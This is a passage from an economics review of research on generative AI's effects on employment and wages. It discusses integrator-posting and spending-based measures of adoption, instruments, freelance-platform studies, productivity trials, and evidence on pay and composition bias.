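### American firms that advertised for AI integrators

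Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a clear decline in junior jobs at American firms that adopted generative AI. The May 2026 version of their study uses LinkedIn profiles and job postings compiled by the company Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms through March 2025.

They could not observe which firms used AI, so they looked for firms that advertised for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 that were for integrators. They counted a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one of these. Only 10,433 firms (3.7 percent) met this test, but they employed 16 percent of the workers in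 the sample.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at those that did not. Junior employment then fell at the adopters, while senior employment kept growing. The table shows four versions of the estimate.

| Comparison | Change in junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters and non-adopters, six quarters into the decline | about −9% |
| The same, relative to senior staff at the same firm | about −9% |
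| Junior jobs with high AI exposure, relative to those with low exposure, by early 2025 | about −7% |
| Eight quarters after a firm's first integrator posting | about −8% |

The second version controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, such as a loss of customers. The third shows that the decline was concentrated in the junior jobs where AI is most useful.

Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring. After early 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to non-adopters, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Adopters hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the fall in hiring was roughly 27 percent. The paper reports about 80 percent because it divides by the average for all firms, 5.06 hires, although adopters are about five times as large as other firms.

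Even 27 percent may be too high, because this regression uses the number of hires instead of the hiring rate. If every firm cut junior hiring by 20 percent, a typical adopter would hire about 3 fewer juniors a quarter and a typical non-adopter 0.8 fewer. The regression would show an effect of −2.2 hires even though both groups had cut hiring by the same percentage. The estimates in the table avoid this problem because they use the logarithm of employment.

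### How good a sign of adoption is a job posting?

To test their measure, Hosseini and Lichtinger checked how often people mentioned generative AI when describing their jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning it rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms, so the postings identify firms where AI-related work grew. But the integrators may have written some of these descriptions, which would then be little evidence that other staff used AI.

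The measure also misses most firms that use AI, since even the Census Bureau's figure for adoption is about five times 3.7 percent. If the missed firms also cut junior jobs because of AI, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

A more serious concern is that firms that advertise for integrators are unusual. Nearly a quarter are in the information sector, compared with 6 percent of other firms, and 47 percent of their junior staff are in highly exposed jobs, compared with 22 percent at other firms. They may have had reasons other than AI to hire fewer junior staff after 2022. Interest rates are an unlikely reason, because these firms had not cut jobs more than others after earlier unexpected rate rises. Remote work is harder to rule out, since firms that adopted it were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

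The content of job postings provides some evidence that AI is the cause. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI could do became less common in adopters' postings for junior jobs after ChatGPT's release, but not in those for senior jobs. Remote work would not obviously have this effect. However, the decline in these tasks for junior jobs is significant only at the 10 percent level.

When junior employment began to fall in early 2023, only roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had posted their first integrator vacancy, because about 30 firms a month were doing so before then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected to automate junior work. But if firms that first advertised in 2024 had been cutting back since early 2023, their junior employment should have been falling before the posting. When each firm is tracked relative to the date of its first posting,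 junior employment is flat for the two years before and begins to fall about two quarters after. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the firms that adopted early account for most of the decline.

### Firms that pay for AI

Kharazian and colleagues measured AI adoption by spending, counting a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. They linked payment records from Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for businesses, to workforce data from Revelio Labs. The linked data cover 21,559 American firms up to February 2026. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, and the third works at Revelio.

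They divided adopters by how much they spent per employee in those three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month and the rest about $3. Over the two years after adoption, total employment at the heavy spenders grew 10.2 percent more than in the comparison group, and entry-level employment grew 12.0 percent more. Neither changed significantly at the light spenders. The confidence interval for their entry-level employment runs from about −5 to +2 percent, which excludes a loss of 9 percent.

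Selection is a serious problem in these comparisons. Venture capitalists had backed 34 percent of adopters but only 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted, and adopters were already growing faster. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. This removes differences between eventual adopters and firms that never adopt, but it does not explain why a firm bought AI when it did. If a firm buys AI when it raises money or wins a large contract, it would have hired more people anyway.

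The results suggest that this happened. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, employment at heavy spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group. Chance alone would produce such a difference in about one month in twenty. The estimated gain reached about 32 percent after 18 months, which seems too large to attribute to tools that initially cost $34 per employee a month. However, software, media and other information firms showed a gain of 13.4 percent with no earlier divergence. The study is good evidence that firms can use AI heavily while hiring beginners, but not that AI caused the hiring.

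### What executives report

Executives know things about their firms that datasets do not record, such as why they left a post vacant. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. The American and British surveys do not pay participants, and staff confirm their identities, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

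Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent on average over the next three years. US executives expected a larger reduction, of 1.2 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed. US employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

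These answers make large total job losses at existing firms unlikely so far. They are weaker evidence about young workers, because a firm can hire fewer beginners and more experienced staff without changing its total headcount. Executives also cannot observe how many people they would have employed without AI, and they may not think of slower hiring as an effect of AI. The survey leaves out firms that do not exist yet, which might create jobs. Even if the forecast is correct, a loss of 0.7 percent would be too small for the Danish study to detect.

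### Why the results conflict

The table compares the three studies of adoption. "Junior" refers to seniority in the American studies and to ages 22 to 25 in the Danish one.

| Study | Data until | Adopters | Junior employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | share of staff unchanged, to within 0.33 points |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | March 2025 | US firms that advertise for AI integrators | −8 to −9% |
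| Kharazian and colleagues, light spenders | February 2026 | US firms spending about $3 per employee a month | −1.7%, not significant |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | February 2026 | US firms spending about $34 per employee a month | +12.0% |

The period covered does not explain why the Danish and American results differ. Junior employment at the American integrator firms had fallen by about 9 percent by mid-2024, within the period the Danish records cover. Newer data could still change the Danish result, since the survey asked about chatbot use in 2024.

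National differences are not a convincing explanation either. Danish employers can hire and dismiss workers about as easily as American ones, and young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in both countries. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) compared large firms in the United States and the European Union up to October 2025. It controlled for firm-wide changes and found that early-career employment in more exposed jobs had fallen by similar amounts in both.

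Britain shows a similar pattern. Bouke Klein Teeselink studied British firms using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI reduced total employment by 4.5 percent and junior positions by 5.8 percent, according to King's College London (2025). But the study compares more and less exposed firms and occupations, as Klein Teeselink explains in an interview with Singh (2026). Like the transatlantic comparison, it cannot show whether the firms that cut jobs were the ones using AI.

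How researchers measure adoption probably matters more. An employer that encourages its staff to use chatbots may leave their jobs as they are, while one that hires a specialist to integrate AI may be planning to reorganise them. But heavy spending on AI also suggests serious commitment, and the firms that spent the most added junior staff.

The two American studies use the same workforce data and define junior staff in the same way, as the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, so the conflict between them cannot come from how they count jobs. The choice of comparison group does not explain it either, because the heavy spenders' entry-level employment still rose by about 11.5 percent relative to firms that never adopted. The main remaining difference is which firms count as adopters. The integrator firms have 546 employees on average, and the heavy spenders have 27. Since both studies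 link firms to Revelio's data, researchers could check what happened to junior employment at Ramp customers that also advertised for integrators.

Selection could explain both American results. Small, well-funded firms that buy AI would probably have grown without it, and large firms with many office jobs may have been reducing junior hiring for other reasons. The Danish comparison is more credible because similar employers made different choices about encouraging chatbots and the researchers asked workers directly about their use of AI. But it measures the effect of that encouragement, which may be smaller than the effect of redesigning jobs around AI.

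AI could also have reduced employment at firms that do not use it. When a company uses AI for work it used to buy from others, any job losses occur outside the company. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier research by one of them, Stevens, which found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent only about three cents more on AI. The adopting firms' headcounts would not include these freelancers.

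Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small in Denmark. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. These checks are convincing for total employment and for people who have jobs, but they are weak evidence about people whom nobody hired. If adopters and non-adopters alike stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work, young people's employment would fall at both. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes and wider economic conditions as possible causes of the Danish decline, and comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot distinguish between the two.

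## Natural experiments, instruments and randomised trials

OpenAI released ChatGPT almost everywhere at once, so AI research has no untreated state like Pennsylvania. Firms also decide for themselves how much to use AI, and even the Danish employers who encouraged chatbots chose to do so. To separate AI's effect from the reasons for adopting it, economists look for an instrument, which is something that made some firms or workers use AI more but had no other influence on their jobs or pay.

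### How an instrument works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company holds a lottery among its business customers and gives half of them free AI licences. A year later, 60 percent of the winners use AI, compared with 40 percent of the losers, and the winners employ 1 percent fewer people. The lottery changed AI use at only a fifth of the firms, so the effect at those firms must be five times as large:

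effect of AI use = difference in employment ÷ difference in AI use = −1% ÷ 0.2 = −5%

The lottery must change how many firms use AI (relevance), which researchers can check. It must also affect employment only through AI use (the exclusion restriction), which they cannot check directly. If the prize also included management advice, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of that advice. Dividing by a small change in AI use magnifies such errors. If the lottery had raised AI use by only 2 percentage points, an unrelated employment difference of 0.1 percent would look like a 5 percent effect of AI. The result also applies only to firms that used AI because of the free licence, which may differ from firms that would have bought it anyway.

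Without a lottery, economists often build a shift-share instrument, which combines a change from outside the firm (the shift) with the firm's earlier exposure to that change (the share). Suppose Bank A used to hire 80 percent of its graduates from University X and 20 percent from University Y, while Bank B did the reverse. Years later, 5 percent of X's graduates at other employers work in AI, compared with 1 percent of Y's. The predicted share of AI specialists is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent at Bank A and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 percent at Bank B. This prediction does not depend on either bank's decisions about AI. It is a valid instrument if the universities the banks once hired from have no connection to the banks' later growth except through AI hiring.

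### University hiring as an instrument

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used an instrument of this kind to study publicly traded American firms from 2014 to 2023. The shares come from the universities that each firm's 2005–2009 staff had attended, and the shifts from how many of each university's graduates worked in AI at other firms. For example, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon hired mainly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street from those in New England.

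To measure adoption, Hampole and colleagues used a language model to extract about a million AI applications from the LinkedIn profiles of people who develop AI for their employers. They compared the wording of each application with O\*NET's task descriptions. A task's exposure at a firm is the share of the firm's AI applications that closely match it. This measure differs between employers, unlike exposure scores that assign one number to each occupation. JPMorgan's fraud detection and forecasting applications overlap most with the tasks of accountants and financial specialists, while Walmart's pricing and supply-chain applications overlap with those of buyers and purchasing managers.

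As these examples suggest, the study mostly covers AI that predicts and classifies. Its data end in 2023 and largely exclude generative AI.

Two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can fare differently. Suppose each has ten equally important tasks. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and the other eight have none. Average exposure is 0.2 in both, but the variance across tasks, which Hampole and colleagues call concentration, is 0 in the first and 0.16 in the second. Their model predicts that employers will cut employment more in the first occupation, because its workers have no unaffected task to move to, while workers in the second can leave two tasks to AI and spend more time on the other eight.

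The estimates fit this prediction. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each measure changed an occupation's employment at a firm over five years.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Ordinary regression | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of the occupation's tasks | −5.7 to −8.7% | −10.4 to −15.6% |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | +1.3 to +1.9% | +7.5 to +9.1% |
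| The firm's overall use of AI | +10 to +11% | almost +20% |

In the version that Hampole and colleagues prefer, the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise is −14.5 percent for average exposure and +7.5 percent for concentration. An occupation in which both rose by that much would therefore lose about 7 percent relative to others at the same firm. The two often rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67.

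Growth at adopting firms offset most of the remaining loss. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3 percent relative to the lowest-paid ones. When Hampole and colleagues included the faster growth of firms that use AI, they found that employment in the highly paid occupations rose slightly. Employment in food preparation, which has little exposure, fell by 4.6 percent because employers there rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

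The instrument's weak point is geography, because firms tend to hire from nearby universities. A boom around Boston, for example, could bring State Street both AI specialists and new business. When Hampole and colleagues dropped the 50 universities and 50 firms with the most AI workers, along with high-tech industries, the estimates shrank only slightly. In their first draft, they used a different instrument, based on which firms had hired from one another, and found similar effects of −14 and +8 percent. These results are reassuring, although both versions rely on hiring networks and LinkedIn profiles.

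A local boom would bias the estimate of firm growth more than the comparison of occupations within a firm, because that comparison removes anything that affects all of the firm's staff equally. The evidence that AI replaced labour in exposed tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that growth offset this. The results are also relative, so they include any growth that came from taking rivals' customers. The occupation estimates leave out computer and mathematical jobs, including programmers, because many people in those jobs build or maintain AI.

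*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) applied a similar test to UK Civil Service vacancies after ChatGPT's release. Roles with higher average exposure had fewer vacancies, and the relationship became statistically significant only in the second year. The delay fits slow adoption in government, but the study doesn't use an instrument, so other causes of falling office recruitment could produce the same pattern.

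### European firms and their American counterparts

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used American firms to build a measure of AI adoption for European ones. Their survey data, from 2019 to 2024, covered about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms a year. They matched each European firm with five American firms in the same sector and size class that were similar in investment per employee, innovation, management and use of bond or share financing. If most of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself.

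Output per worker was 4 percent higher at firms that this method classed as adopters. Employment was 1.2 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3.2 to +0.8 percent. Firms that reported using AI employed about 8 percent more people than other firms, which suggests firms that were already larger were more likely to adopt it.

The exclusion restriction is doubtful. Two European firms in the same sector and of the same size get different American matches because they differ in investment, innovation, management or finance, any of which can affect productivity and employment directly. The regression controls for some financial differences but not for innovation or management, so good management could explain part of the 4 percent.

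The employment interval is also too narrow for an effect of AI use, because Aldasoro and colleagues put the American adoption measure straight into the regression instead of dividing its effect on employment by its effect on European adoption. In the lottery example, this would mean reporting −1 percent instead of −5. If European firms with AI-using matches were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI themselves, the interval would run from about −16 to +4 percent. The survey question also covered "big data analytics", which many firms used before generative AI existed. The study is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots on jobs.

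*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a shift-share instrument to study generative AI directly, multiplying an occupation's exposure by average adoption elsewhere in the same European country. The outcome is whether workers say technology has removed or created tasks in their jobs, not whether employment changed. The exclusion restriction could fail because countries that adopted AI quickly may also have more remote work, which affects many of the same occupations.

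### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects of AI. A client who no longer needs a copywriter can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes these markets as especially responsive to new technology because they have high turnover and little regulation.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group.

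The 2 percent probably understates the loss of jobs. Freelancers start no job in most months, and Hui and colleagues used a transformation that resembles a logarithm but allows zeros. With so many zeros, its coefficients are not true percentages. Their other estimates are easier to interpret. The chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, and freelancers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply about 14 percent fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

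Hui and colleagues repeated the test for designers and artists, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. The estimates were almost identical to those for writers, at −2.1 percent for jobs and −5.2 percent for earnings. This makes it more likely that AI caused the declines, because another explanation would have to account for why they began in the spring for designers and in the winter for writers.

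Freelancers with higher past earnings on the platform lost more, if anything, whereas in the American payroll data the losses are concentrated among beginners. Part of the difference may arise because freelancers who rarely find work have few jobs to lose. Clients may also have seen less reason to pay for a top writer once cheaper ones could use ChatGPT.

Other data show falling demand for writing. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises research by Demirci and colleagues, who studied job posts on a large platform. Eight months after ChatGPT came out, demand for writing and coding had dropped 21 percent relative to demand for manual-intensive work. Image generators had a similar effect, reducing posts for image creation by 17 percent. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that content-writing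 posts fell more than twice as fast as all posts between early 2023 and early 2025.

Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of work. In 43 of them, either ChatGPT use was relatively high and the share of Upwork posts fell, or use was relatively low and the share rose. About 32 would be expected to fit this pattern if ChatGPT use and changes in post share were unrelated. The result is more convincing because they measured ChatGPT use by dividing each category's share of ChatGPT conversations by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A category with unusually few posts at that time would appear to have high ChatGPT use and would tend to gain posts later, which is the opposite of what they found. But the comparison is descriptive, and the 20 exceptions show that other changes in demand matter too.

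### Clients who switched to AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) observes the clients instead, using payments that firms made through Ramp, Stevens's employer. It groups firms by how much of their spending went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 and follows them to the third quarter of 2025. Relative to the firms that had relied least on freelancers, those that had relied most on them cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points.

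Stevens estimates that these heaviest users of freelancers spent three extra cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, although dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents. The estimate for the next group was 30 cents. These amounts exclude the cost of the engineers and computing a firm may need to use AI.

Grouping firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter creates another problem. Some firms were in the top group because they had a large project that spring, and their freelance spending would have fallen afterwards even without AI. The top group's freelance spending had been significantly higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT. If part of the later fall was a return to normal, AI replaced less freelance work than the estimate implies, and firms spent more on AI for each dollar of freelance work it replaced. A return to normal cannot explain why the same firms spent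 more on AI, so some replacement is likely. But most AI spending cannot have come from freelance budgets, because across all the firms, freelance platforms' share of spending fell by about 0.5 percentage points while AI's share rose by almost 3.

### From gigs to jobs

A freelance contract often covers one task, such as proofreading a report. If AI can do that task, the client has no reason to hire. An employee's job combines many tasks, and Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the researchers who studied Upwork, gives the examples of answering emails, attending meetings and managing subordinates. In terms of the model that Hampole and colleagues use, a proofreading contract has high average exposure and no other tasks the worker could shift effort to, while a staff editor may have several.

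Employers also adjust more slowly because contracts last longer and dismissals are costly. Freelance losses could therefore be an early sign of what will happen to employees, or they could overstate it. The Upwork data do not show which, and they leave out work that freelancers found elsewhere. The sample includes only people with active profiles in April 2023, so it misses freelancers who had already closed their accounts, which would make the estimated loss too small.

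### What productivity trials measure

Randomised trials solve the problem of selection because chance decides who gets the AI tool. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave people writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. The tool cut the time the tasks took by about 40 percent, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages for its customer support staff, so they could compare workers who already had it with workers who did not yet. Productivity rose by about 14 percent, with larger gains for less experienced staff.

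These are credible estimates of how AI changes output on given tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) points out that Noy and Zhang's large effects apply to specific tasks over a short period. If writing takes a fifth of someone's working time, cutting writing time by 40 percent frees only 8 percent of their hours. The same paper also describes a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in which AI improved the results of high-performing entrepreneurs by 0.20 standard deviations but worsened those of low performers by 0.11.

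Whether such a gain reduces employment depends on demand, as in Bessen's model. If each support worker handles 14 percent more enquiries and the number of enquiries stays the same, the company needs about 12 percent fewer working hours (1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88). Larger gains for beginners could lead a company to hire more of them in place of expensive veterans, or to hire fewer because each does more work.

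A longer trial would not solve this, because the trial randomises which workers get the tool, while the company decides how many people to hire. If the assistant works so well that the company cancels next year's intake, but all its current workers keep their jobs, comparing those with and without the tool will show no effect on employment. The people the company would have hired are in neither group. To measure effects on hiring, researchers need variation in AI access between firms.

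### Designs that could measure hiring

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) calls randomising access across firms generally infeasible and uses a natural experiment instead. GitHub reviewed its contracts with business customers at different times, and the study compares firms with early reviews to firms with later ones. It estimates how the reviews changed adoption of the programming assistant Copilot, and then how hiring, separations and employment changed.

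This design comes closer to measuring AI's effect on employment than a productivity trial does, because it includes both the labour that Copilot saves and any extra software that firms build. It only works if the date of a review is unrelated to the firm's hiring plans. That is plausible if the date depends on when the firm signed its contract years earlier, but not if growing firms ask for early reviews. The later firms stop being an untreated comparison group once they have had their reviews, so the design is better suited to measuring effects over months than over many years.

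Restrictions on access could also serve as natural experiments. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, but few employers would change their workforce in so short a time, and users could get around the block by hiding their location. A restriction that lasted a year or more and covered one industry or region would be more useful, provided regulators had not imposed it because of what was happening to jobs there.

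Price changes are more practical, because an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms without denying anyone access. The trial would have to be large. Suppose a discount raises AI use from 40 to 60 percent of firms, and using AI reduces junior employment by 8 percent, about as much as Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters. Junior employment would then be only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 percent lower on average at firms offered the discount. If the change in junior employment has a standard deviation of 20 percent across firms, researchers would need about 2,450 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large AI supplier has enough business customers, but it would have to link them to payroll records. Giving the discount to every firm in randomly chosen cities would also let researchers count jobs that adopters take from local competitors.

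## Measuring effects on wages

An employer that needs less of some kind of work can hire fewer people, offer lower pay, or both. It will mostly reduce employment if salaries are hard to cut, and reduce pay more if workers have few alternatives and will accept less. In minimum wage research, the law changes pay, and the own-wage elasticity measures how employment responds. AI can change pay and employment at once, so economists have to estimate its effect on pay separately. Their estimates so far disagree on whether AI raises or lowers pay.

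### Why pay is harder to read than headcount

Wages adjust slowly when demand for workers changes. Most employers review salaries about once a year and rarely cut them in cash terms, so weaker demand for paralegals, for example, may first appear as raises below inflation or lower offers to new recruits.

Pay records are also incomplete. The ADP payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed include base salary but not bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips or company shares. These extras are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, where an employer could halve a bonus without changing the recorded salary.

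Average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes, a problem called composition bias. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at $60,000 and ten seniors at $120,000, an average of $90,000. It stops hiring juniors, and four of them leave over the next year. Although nobody gets a raise, average pay rises 8.3 percent, to $97,500 for the remaining sixteen workers.

Looking only at juniors reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the juniors who remain have been at the firm longer and usually earn more than new recruits. The bias can also go the other way. A firm that starts hiring graduates instead of experienced staff lowers its average starting pay, even if it pays each kind of recruit as much as before.

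### Automating simple tasks or expert ones

Even perfect data might show pay rising in some exposed jobs and falling in others. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on which tasks a technology takes over. In their model, each worker has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't do. People with more expertise can do every task that people with less can, plus others that they can't.

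If a computer takes over an occupation's simple tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones. Fewer people are qualified for the job, so pay rises and employment falls. If the computer takes over the expert tasks, people without expert training can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls.

Their main example compares two clerical jobs that computers changed after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost more demanding tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

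| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. Separately from expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

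These are associations over four decades in which much else changed. The growth of warehousing, for example, may explain part of the rise in employment of inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks could have fallen because firms needed only so much accounting, rather than because few people were qualified. Changes in who holds these jobs may also contribute. As Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement*, automating simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers", which raises average pay even if those who stay get no raise.

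If the argument applies to AI, two occupations with the same exposure score could see opposite changes in pay, and a study that averages over them could find no effect. Workers in the same occupation may also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modelled automation by language models in office and administrative jobs. In their results, workers who specialise in processing information leave these jobs and lose pay, while those who specialise in dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and gain pay.

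### Base pay in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations, at any age. They concluded that employers had adjusted employment rather than base pay.

To check for composition bias, they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, and not only for young workers. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, while older workers' starting pay rose slightly faster in more exposed jobs.

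Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these differences small compared with the roughly 20-point gap in young people's employment. A pay gap of 3 or 4 percent would also be small by that standard, but it would be a substantial effect on pay.

They suggest two reasons why pay has changed so little. Gains in some jobs may offset losses in others, as Autor and Thompson's argument allows, or pay may be slow to adjust. Slow adjustment is a better explanation for existing staff than for new hires, because employers set new hires' pay afresh. Even so, a firm may hesitate to pay newcomers less than colleagues in the same job.

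Changes in which workers get hired can make wage data misleading, as software development shows. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the gap later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the faster growth could have occurred because firms mainly cut back on hiring lower-paid engineers.

### Lower pay in exposed firms and occupations

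The first version of *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) ranked American firms by how exposed their staff's occupations were to AI just before ChatGPT's release. It found that starting pay fell by 4.5 percent at the more exposed four-fifths of firms, relative to the least exposed fifth. Starting pay fell by 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level staff, but not for seniors. The exposed firms also began to hire less educated people for junior and mid-level positions, which could explain part of the decline.

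The second version, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), compares occupations within the same industry or firm and controls for remote work. It covers only industries that rely heavily on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. The table shows how pay changed after 2022 in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

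| Pay measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage in an official survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay stated in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions | −1.8%, not significant |

Junior pay fell at every age, with the largest estimated drop among juniors over 40. The employment losses, however, are concentrated among people in their early twenties.

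The 10.8 percent fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any single level of seniority. Differences between the samples may explain this. If they do not, new positions in exposed occupations must have shifted towards lower-paid levels, which would be composition bias. Such a shift would be hard to reconcile with the decline in junior hiring that other researchers found. Controlling for new workers' sex, race, education and experience barely changes the overall estimate, but these controls do not include the position's seniority.

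The starting salaries are estimates that the data company Revelio derives from job advertisements, pay websites, visa applications and a household survey, using details such as the firm, job title and location. Advertised pay, which Revelio observes directly, also fell, so a fault in the estimates is a less likely explanation for the fall in starting salaries. However, in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, California and Washington began requiring many employers to state pay in job advertisements, which changed the mix of advertisements that mention pay.

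The official survey avoids both problems, but its result depends on how Azar and colleagues weight the data. The average decline since ChatGPT's release is 4.6 percent with their preferred weights, which are meant to make more and less exposed occupations comparable. Their other coefficients imply a decline of about 1.3 percent without those weights and 6.8 percent with another weighting method. The estimated decline was also larger in 2024, at 6.7 percent, than in 2025, even though the survey pools responses from three years and should therefore show a fall in pay gradually. The evidence for some decline is fairly good, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

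Employment in exposed occupations did not change detectably in the official survey, but Azar and colleagues' results on job moves suggest how pay could fall without job losses. The share of workers who left their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, and a drop in moves to other jobs accounted for 2.8 of those points. People often get a raise by changing employers or threatening to, so fewer outside offers can hold down pay.

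Workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, a sign of monopsony power. Under a simple monopsony formula, the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what the employer pays would have grown from about 10 to 17 percent of the wage in the most exposed fifth of the sample. Azar and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration and note that weaker demand for exposed work could produce the same pattern.

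### Higher pay in exposed industries

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) instead found gains in both wages and employment. It studied local industries, such as oil in Texas and Oklahoma, measuring each one's exposure to AI from its mix of occupations before the pandemic. It tracked them from 2017 to 2024 in official records covering over 95 percent of American employers.

In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised employment by 3.9 percent and total pay by 4.8 percent by 2024. Most of the extra pay went to additional workers, since pay per worker rose by only about 0.9 percent (1.048 ÷ 1.039 = 1.009). Output rose by 10 percent according to the article and 7 percent according to the working paper's abstract, so workers' share of output fell under either figure.

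Makridis and Johnston also examined hourly wages in the American Community Survey. By 2023–2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI had raised wages by 1.0 to 1.1 percent, with a larger gain for workers aged 22 to 30 (1.4 percent) than for older workers (0.95 percent). The gains were much larger when they did not hold occupation constant, from which they infer that many people moved into better-paid occupations. But the survey covers different people each year, so exposed industries may instead have hired people who already earned more elsewhere.

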